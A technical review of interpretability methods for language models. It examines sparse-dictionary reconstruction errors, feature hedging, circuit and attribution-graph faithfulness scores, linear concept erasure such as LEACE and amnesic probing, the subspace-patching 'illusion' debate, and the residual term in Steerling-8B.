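For perpendicular directions, the best choice subtracts 0.5 from each strength and sets anything below zero to zero. The cue's latent becomes 2.5, and all 100 reasoning latents become zero. The whole reasoning process goes into the error, even though all of its directions are in the dictionary.

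An analyst would then credit the cue with behaviour that depends on the reasoning. Widening the dictionary might help if a new latent represented the whole pattern, but no single latent can do that if the pattern changes from one problem to the next.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their sparse dictionary reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they did more damage than their size seemed to justify.

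Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A completely random change spreads evenly over all directions, so much of it falls along those to which the model is less sensitive.

Lee and Heimersheim also compared the reconstruction error with two other changes to the activation. In one, they moved the activation along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In the other, they moved it along the difference between two real activations. On about 2 million tokens, both changes generally had effects close to those of the reconstruction error. The effects were nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers, and they do not explain why.

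So the errors do real damage, but not an unusual amount for their size, at least in the layers where the match is close. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features that the network uses. We would then expect a dictionary that missed some of those features to leave errors about as damaging as such a difference. Lee and Heimersheim also found that ordinary autoencoders with fewer active latents left errors that did more damage at the same length, which fits this explanation.

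### When missing features end up in the latents

Part of a missing feature can also end up in the latent for a correlated feature, as in the earlier example of dogs and labradors. Chanin and colleagues attribute this problem, called feature hedging, to the reconstruction loss.

The two features, "dog" and "labrador", are perpendicular directions of length 1. A text contains "dog" alone 30 per cent of the time, both features 10 per cent of the time, and neither in the remaining 60 per cent. The autoencoder has one latent, which uses the same direction to read the activation and to reconstruct it.

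If the latent points exactly along "dog", it reconstructs the dog texts perfectly and misses "labrador" completely in the others. The average squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100. Now tilt the latent towards "labrador" by an angle θ. The average squared error becomes

0.3 × sin²θ + 0.1 × (cos θ − sin θ)²

The error is smallest, at 0.070, when tan 2θ = 2/3, which puts θ at about 17 degrees. Training moves toward the mixed latent because it cuts the error by 30 per cent.

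| Text contains | Dog in the reconstruction | Labrador in the reconstruction | Dog in the error | Labrador in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| Dog and labrador | 1.19 | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.64 |

The latent is credited with about a third of the "labrador" feature when a labrador is present. When there is none, the latent still adds 0.28 of that feature, which the error has to cancel. The error node for a sentence about dogs that doesn't mention labradors would then contain a correction for the "labrador" feature.

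If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the missing one. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging only in some cases where the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. It did not help when one feature implied the other or when the features tended not to occur together.

To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents. They then measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. Without hedging, adding latents should not remove anything from the old ones.

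In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in narrow dictionaries, but it was present at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. Allowing very few active latents seemed to make hedging worse in one type of autoencoder, though width mattered far more. However, widening the dictionary encourages absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

Hedging also shows why a low reconstruction error can mislead. The tilted latent has the lower error but is a worse "dog" detector.

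### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Because Marks and colleagues put errors and latents in the same graph, they can test how much a behaviour depends on each. In one task, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to choose between "do" and "does". They select the nodes with the largest estimated effects and replace all the others with their average values. The score for the resulting circuit is

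faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, and the empty circuit has every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the smaller circuits include error nodes, each a whole vector. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm. This makes sense because a residual-stream error affects everything the network has computed up to that layer, while an MLP error affects only one layer's contribution.

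The latents were also necessary. Removing only a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with every error left in place. Because the behaviour needs both the latents and the errors, the losses from removing each separately can add up to more than the model's full performance.

Another experiment shows that errors don't always matter much. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession only 61.9 per cent of the time. The researchers inspected 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed them. Its answers then matched gender 54.0 per cent of the time, close to chance, and profession 88.5 per cent of the time.

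This method removes latents and leaves the errors in place. If the errors had carried much of the gender information that the classifier used, its answers would have continued to track gender. The latents therefore seem to have carried nearly all of that information.

### The same test on a larger model

Researchers later repeated the verb test on Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the residual-stream errors again did the most damage. They also found a problem with the faithfulness score, which averaged 0.83 for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes but was far outside the range from 0 to 1 on some prompts.

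This happens because the denominator can be very small. If the full model beats the empty circuit by only 0.05 on some prompt and the circuit beats the empty circuit by 1, the score for that prompt is 20. A few prompts like this can dominate the mean. The researchers therefore kept only the prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, a third of the total. The mean fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

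Marks and colleagues' published formula averages the model's preferences before dividing, so a single prompt can't distort the score in this way. But averaging would also hide whether the circuit works on some prompts and fails on others. A score of 0.53 could come from a circuit that captures about half of the mechanism on every prompt, or from one that captures all of it on about half of the prompts.

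### The scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to their attribution graphs, each of which covers a single answer, so that the graphs match the model's output. Without these terms, their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the model's top prediction on 50 per cent of test prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, describes the error terms as unique to each input. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the latents explain the answer.

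Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on the errors. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1.

- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or the prompt instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the answer count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that an analyst can trace all the way back to the prompt.

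Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and each node gets 80 per cent of its input from the previous step and 20 per cent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because error nodes add some influence at every step.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer, one example prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.37 |
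| Cross-layer transcoder, same prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The last row, from November 2026, comes from a different model and different prompts, so the rows don't measure progress over time. In that row, nodes get about 90 per cent of their input from latents or the prompt, but 38 per cent of the influence on the answer starts at an error node.

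The first two rows have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because their path lengths differ. On another prompt, about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If each step keeps 78 per cent of the influence in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, the replacement scores would be about 0.40 and 0.60, close to the published 0.37 and 0.61. This check is rough because the lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because its errors are smaller.

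Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may skip steps that the network takes. On the capitals prompt, the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into latents at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the network works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves this out, despite its better score.

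The scores also fall when researchers simplify a graph for display, because the deleted nodes then count as errors. One graph for completing an acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default of 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Some of the network's computation appears in neither the latents nor the errors. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so even a graph with no errors would leave out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed attention there.

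High scores are also easy to get with components that nobody can interpret. The full set of a network's neurons reproduces each MLP exactly, so a graph made from all of them would have no error nodes and score 1 on both measures.

### Disagreement between training runs

The boundary between latents and error also depends on the random numbers used to start training. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two autoencoders that differed only in these numbers, and about 53 per cent of their latents matched. The overlap was lower in wider dictionaries. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable, so a latent with a sensible label may not appear in another run.

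Longer training may make dictionaries more consistent across runs. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied a small network trained on arithmetic and found that the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, while dictionaries from different runs kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping when the error levels off would therefore end training long before the latents have settled.

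*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found that, in most configurations tested, more than half of the latents shared between runs corresponded to single neurons of the original network. Widening the transcoders added few new shared latents.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how this instability affects whole graphs. Li trained autoencoders for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M in eight runs. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, with at most 32 active at a time. The graph for each run recorded how strongly every latent at the first layer affected every latent at the next.

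When Li matched latents one to one between runs with different starting points, the matches reproduced 22 per cent of a graph, measured by its squared weights. Writing each latent as a combination of several latents from the other run raised the figure to 57 per cent. Only a fifth of the latents' directions matched a single latent in the other run. The runs therefore seem to represent much of the same information but divide it up differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly concludes that separate runs can recover the same subspace without agreeing on the individual features.

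Attribution graphs usually include only active latents, which removes much of the agreement between runs. One run's full graph reproduced 85 per cent of the part of the other run's graph that involved active latents. When Li kept only the active latents in the first run's graph, this fell to 47 per cent. Most of the loss came from latents that had narrowly missed being active. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of it, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent.

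This matters for error nodes because an inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction. If a latent narrowly makes the cutoff in one run but its counterpart narrowly misses it in another, the part of the activation credited to the latent in the first run goes to other latents or to the error in the second, even though the network is the same.

### Three readings of a large error node

A large error node may contain features that the dictionary lacks. It may also be a by-product of how the dictionary selects latents, or it may only look important because removing it disrupts the network. Enlarging the dictionary may help with missing features, but not necessarily with the other two problems.

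Besides the linear error that shrinks as dictionaries grow, the best evidence that the error contains missing features comes from patching. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, copying an error node's value from a prompt with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, moved the model towards the verb that fits the prompt the value came from. Random disruption could weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, but there is no particular reason for it to favour the other one. At least some of these errors must therefore contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

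Engels and colleagues suggest in the published version of their paper that the autoencoder introduces some of the error. A hard limit on the number of active latents can cause such error. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the strongest latent, and an activation contains 0.50 of a feature u and 0.49 of a perpendicular feature v. The reconstruction is 0.50u, and the error is 0.49v even though v has its own latent.

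If the coefficient of v increases by 0.02, the autoencoder switches latents, so the reconstruction becomes 0.51v and the error becomes 0.50u. The activation moves by 0.02, but the reconstruction moves by 0.71 and the error moves almost as far in the opposite direction.

Li found this kind of switching in public autoencoders with a fixed limit on active latents. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The latents that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation, and the error cancelled the excess. In an autoencoder without a fixed limit, the ratio was 0.045.

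Errors that change like this cause trouble for any method that holds them fixed. Li predicted which latents would be active after an intervention, put their new values into the model, and kept the old error. This described the latents more accurately than simpler assumptions did, but it predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. The predicted change in the model's preference between two verb forms was off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 when assuming that the same latents stayed active and 0.237 when assuming no change at all.

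Attribution graphs also hold their errors fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after an intervention, the effects in such a graph were reasonably close to those in the real network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the graph's fixed normalisation explains much of the mismatch in size. Their transcoders have no fixed limit on active latents, so switching may matter less there.

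Ablating the error leaves the network with a reconstruction that it would never produce itself. Small changes to a network's own activations usually have little effect on its output, as if each activation sat on a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no such plateaus around activations built from an autoencoder's latents. Later layers may therefore process a pure reconstruction badly, regardless of what information the error contained.

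In one of the Gemma-2-2B experiments, the researchers tried to locate the damage caused by removing errors. Removing the residual-stream errors at the last word, in all but the final two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Resetting about 25 important latents in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the damage passed through a small number of latents. The result doesn't show whether the errors supplied information needed to compute those latents or whether removing the errors disrupted the layers that compute them.

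A better control would replace each error with the error from another sentence that has the same kind of subject. This would preserve the error's usual size and directions, much like the improved baseline of Lee and Heimersheim, as well as the information about the subject's number. If performance stayed high, the damage from ordinary ablation would probably come from disruption. If performance fell sharply, the errors would have to contain something more specific to each sentence or depend closely on the latents beside them. Restoring only the linear error, and then only the nonlinear error, would show which part the later latents depend on.

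Missing content probably makes up a large part of most residual-stream errors, since about half of a typical error is linearly predictable and wider dictionaries reduce that half. But an individual error node can be smaller or larger than the content the dictionary has missed. It can be smaller because hedging puts some of the missing content into latents with other names, and larger because latents that narrowly miss the cutoff leave content in the error that the dictionary already has.

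## Measurements of what remains after a probe direction is removed

A linear probe identifies one direction in an activation, so removing that direction leaves nearly all of the activation in place. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers often remove the probe's direction and run the network on the remainder. If the behaviour doesn't change, they conclude that the network doesn't need the property. That conclusion is sound only if the remainder contains no information about the property.

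### Perpendicular directions can share information

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the round and texture cues from the earlier regression example, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A probe for roundness uses only the first number, so deleting its direction changes a photograph's activation from (2, 2.3) to (0, 2.3). Texture still predicts 81 per cent of the variance in roundness, even though the two directions are perpendicular. A new probe would estimate the photograph's roundness at 0.9 × 2.3, or about 2.1.

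Iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion until linear classifiers fail. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.

In the example, this takes two rounds and deletes the whole activation, including the 19 per cent of texture's variance that is unrelated to roundness. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender associations, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

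The loop needs many rounds because a classifier's direction need not match the direction in which the classes differ on average. As long as some difference between the class averages remains, another classifier can find it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes that difference directly. One such projection made gender about as hard to recover as 35 rounds did, and it changed other relationships between words less.

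Newer models show the same inefficiency. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses AUC to measure how well probes detect whether a model's answer is correct. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. In Llama-3B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, it started between 0.91 and 0.94 and was still between 0.72 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of deleting directions. A method that optimises the projection itself brought it to about 0.5, which is chance. Overfitting may partly explain the inefficiency. GPT-2's first probe had a perfect AUC on its training data, so some of the directions that the loop deleted probably reflected chance patterns in that data.

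### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a single formula, based on a proof that these statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- No linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

If the loss is convex and all classes have the same average activation, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction. The classifier's average score in each class equals its score for that shared average activation. Because the loss is convex, its average loss in each class is at least the loss from predicting that score for every input.

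For an activation x with mean μ, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that equalises the averages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a steering vector gives the same result if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

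In the example, LEACE turns (round, texture) into (0, texture − 0.9 × round), so (2, 2.3) becomes (0, 0.5). Suppose the network's output is round + texture.

| Method | What is left | Variance in roundness it predicts | Average fall in output per unit of roundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the probe's direction | texture | 81% | 1 |
| Iterative projection, two rounds | nothing | 0% | 1.9 |
| LEACE | texture − 0.9 × round | 0% | 1.9 |

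The table suggests a limit on every method of this kind. Deleting one direction gives the correct effect of 1 here but leaves roundness readable. LEACE makes roundness unreadable but also removes the part of texture that varies with it, so roundness's estimated effect is 1.9, the same as under the features-first rule.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the formula, and it covers average loss, not rankings or accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples usefully when both groups have the same average score. Suppose four round fruits score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four other fruits score −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average zero, but calling every fruit with a negative score "round" and the rest "not round" is right for six of the eight.

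Nonlinear classifiers can recover much more. If round fruit scored 1 or −1 equally often and all other fruit scored 0, the averages would match, but the square of the score would identify round fruit perfectly. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Nonlinear erasers can remove more of this information. The one in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) left three kinds of nonlinear probe within about seven percentage points of the accuracy of guessing the most common label on three datasets. Such tests cover only the probes tried, and *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the activation is intractable in general.

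He and colleagues also prove that erasure can conflict with keeping a related property. They study chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Suppose an eraser made the tube linearly unreadable among patients with the same diagnosis. The average activation would then depend only on the diagnosis, with values m₁ and m₀. Patients with and without a tube would still differ on average by

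β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the difference in how common the diagnosis is in the two groups. To make this zero when β isn't, the eraser has to make m₁ equal m₀, which removes the linear signal for the diagnosis too. In their experiments, LEACE left the tube detectable within each diagnosis and also made the diagnosis harder to predict. A fall in diagnostic accuracy after erasing the tube is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the tube.

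### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared how well a probe could read a property from BERT with how much BERT's word predictions worsened when that property was removed. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The last column comes from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), which repeated the test for three properties.

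| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after iterative projection | After deleting random directions | Word accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% | 87% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 12% | 56% | 71% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% | – |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | – |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% | – |

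A probe could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the words were visible, and lowered it by about one percentage point when they were hidden. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the drop in BERT's accuracy after removal, though six is a small sample.

How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the removal method. Removing grammatical relations by iterative projection deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy by 87 points, while removing them with LEACE lowered it by 7. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the iterative method, deleting random directions lowered accuracy more than deleting the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT used either property. LEACE passed this random-deletion control each time, because deleting the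 same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 per cent.

*LEACE* also reports the effect of using the formula to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of a model. LLaMA-30B's prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while random deletion had no visible effect. Pythia-12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that uses only token frequencies. As with the removal of the 24-number bottleneck, an increase this large probably comes partly from general disruption to the model.

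### Deleting a single direction

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested the common practice of deleting only one direction. It used small networks that tracked a running state, such as bracket nesting depth or whether a string had contained an odd number of 1s so far (its parity). After the deletion, a newly trained probe was nearly always as accurate as the original. In one transformer, the new probe still recovered bracket depth perfectly, although the deletion had reduced the network's task accuracy by almost a third. Accuracy fell because the deletion disturbed one copy of the information, while other copies remained.

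The opposite error, missing information that a network uses, was just as common. For parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of accuracy, which would usually suggest that the networks didn't need the information. Jiang then used iterative projection to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 4 per cent.

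Jiang found similar losses on parity in two fine-tuned language models, Pythia-160M (71 per cent) and Mamba-130M (89 per cent). But erasure in these models was usually incomplete even after 256 directions, and the results varied widely between runs. The bracket results also need careful interpretation, because deleting 100 random dimensions reduced the transformer's accuracy by 59 per cent. In one small network, parity became linearly unreadable after 23 deletions but performance didn't change, possibly because the network used a nonlinear copy of parity.

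A model's behaviour can also change while a probe's score stays almost the same. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, ablating components that fed only the model's answer changed the answer in every case but barely affected the probe's score.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching a direction can also give it credit for work done in the remainder. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

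0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

When the network runs on 1 and the experimenter patches in the direction h₁ + h₂ from a run on 5, that sum has to rise from 1 to 5. The patch divides the increase equally between h₁ and h₂, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that patching h₃ would give. The patched direction therefore gets full credit, although h₃, which normally determines the output, is in the remainder. The patch used variation in h₁, which does not affect the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

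Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model finishes a sentence with the correct name. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to encode the order of the names, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
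| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct preference, so the layer doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. By contrast, patching a direction learned in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. Patching only the readable part of that direction still reduced the preference by 127.5 per cent.

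Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations often extend into directions that the next layer ignores, so losing an effect when those directions are removed proves little. They apply this removal test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The part of h₃ that the next layer reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃.

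This counterexample depends on the vector's length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code, the standard patching formula gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with one output, patching the only readable direction always determines the result. The toy network is therefore too small to test the criterion. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-2's MLP, because it has 768 outputs.

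Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would be a reduction of about 50 per cent on the chosen measure. That is true, but GPT-2 began with average odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction on that measure lowers them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipate the objection by noting that several components usually share a task, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

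The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues also found that the order of the names was easy to patch in the residual stream and almost absent from the MLP. The patched direction accounts for the effect of the intervention, but not for GPT-2's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues also patched the whole component, which helps to distinguish the intervention's effect from the model's normal behaviour.

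### Insertions, removals and redundancy

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found another gap between adding and removing information. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small and scored each latent's contribution to a sentiment probe. Their main scoring method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs relative to a set of background examples.

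They then deleted the only emotional word from 100 sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of 100 neutral ones. When used to identify the latents whose activity had changed, the scores had an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

This kind of redundancy can't by itself explain a difference between inserting and deleting. Deleting a word and putting it back involve the same two sentences, so the same latents change by the same amounts. The difference must come from which sentence received the scores or from how the two sets of edits differed.

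Both probably matter. For a linear probe, a latent's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity. Suppose a latent has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.1, and its activity rises from 0 to 3 when the word is present. Its score is then 5.8 with the word and −0.2 without it, so scoring the edited sentence favours insertions. But this can't fully explain the gap, because scores averaged over 2,000 other sentences showed nearly the same one (0.792 and 0.509).

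The position of the edits could explain the rest. All the scores came from the last token. Insertions always added a similar clause just before that token, so they probably changed many of the same latents each time, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same words at the same positions and score the version that contains them.

An experimenter could test for redundancy directly by ablating the affected latents one at a time and then together. If the latents duplicate each other, ablating them together should have a larger effect than the separate ablations added up. Jiang's results are better evidence that such redundancy exists. In the fine-tuned Mamba model, patching the activation at a late layer recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference between two parity answers, but deleting the probe's direction at the last layer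 had almost no effect. The comparison is uneven because the patch replaced a whole vector and the deletion removed one direction. However, deleting many directions caused a much larger loss, which also points to redundant copies.

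## Steerling-8B, a released language model with a built-in residual

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a block of text. Steerling-8B's developers trained it from scratch with both labelled concepts and a residual, so they had to manage the competition between the two in a full-sized language model. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives an MMLU score of 46.4 per cent, about the same as the score of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

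### How the model divides its hidden state

For each token, the last layer of the network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the labelled part. Each of 33,732 concepts has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned direction, and k̂ adds up the directions, scaled by the activations.
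- û is the discovered part. The model builds it in the same way from 101,196 concepts that have no labels during training.
- ε is the residual, h − k̂ − û.

The labels come from Atlas, an automatic pipeline that the company used to annotate more than a trillion tokens. Each label applies to a chunk of text, typically around 150 tokens for web text, rather than to a particular word. Training therefore requires only that a labelled concept be active somewhere in its chunk.

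The discovered concepts get their names afterwards, from the tokens each direction promotes most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. To save memory, the model builds all 101,196 directions from 256 shared ones. The discovered part can therefore vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and many combinations of discovered concepts could produce the same û.

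Because the output layer is linear, the score for a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. No approximation is involved.

### Why an exact split is weak evidence

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The residual, ε, ensures that the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without any concepts. If someone replaced every concept direction in the finished model with a random vector, ε would change to compensate, so the predictions would stay the same. The split would still be exact, just as a poor sparse autoencoder's output and its reconstruction error still sum to the original activation.

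The developers' paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, calls this danger residual domination and warns that it would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

Editing an activation in the concept layer doesn't show whether a concept deserves its credit either. Suppose "chemistry" contributes 2 to the score for "acid". If an experimenter sets its activation to zero and holds ε fixed, the score falls by 2, but removing a random direction that contributed 2 would have the same effect. If the model recalculates ε, the residual's contribution rises by 2 and the score doesn't change.

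*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no such leftover term and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. That design trained û to match whatever the true labels left unexplained, a target the paper calls the residual. On the page for its software package, Guide Labs still describes the discovered part as "residual features" and ε as a "small correction term". By that description, the released model has two residual terms, a fitted one (the discovered part) and a remainder (ε). The remainder can still compete with the concepts during training, because training also changes the hidden state from which the model subtracts them.

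### How training limits the residual

**Residual dropout** randomly removes values of ε during training. With a complete residual, the sum equals h whatever the concept directions are, so improving those directions cannot improve the predictions. Dropout breaks this equality, so predictions get worse when the other two parts capture little of h. The developers used a rate of 10 per cent for the main training run and 30 per cent for mid-training, a shorter run of 150 billion tokens that followed.

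**The reconstruction loss** trains the discovered part to match what the labels leave over:

loss = ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Here k̂_true is the labelled part with the true labels in place of the predicted activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that a perfect match makes ε zero. Substituting û = h − k̂_true into the definition of ε gives a slightly different result:

ε = k̂_true − k̂

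This is zero only if the labelled part is also correct at that token. Suppose a chunk has the label "chemistry" and the model activates the concept at only one token, which is enough to satisfy the concept loss. If the true label applies to every token in the chunk, then even a perfect û leaves the whole "chemistry" direction in ε at all the other tokens, so the residual holds a concept that has a label.

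The loss moves content from ε into the discovered concepts. Its gradient reaches only the discovered head, the small network that computes those concepts' activations, so the loss also doesn't enlarge the labelled part.

**The independence loss** penalises covariance between k̂ and û, again by adjusting only û. It can conflict with the reconstruction loss. Suppose one entry of h is round + texture, the two have a correlation of 0.9 as in the earlier example, and the labelled part supplies round. The reconstruction loss is then minimised when û = texture. Because texture varies with roundness, the independence loss is lower when û = texture − 0.9 × round. That leaves 0.9 × round for ε, so the residual again receives labelled content.

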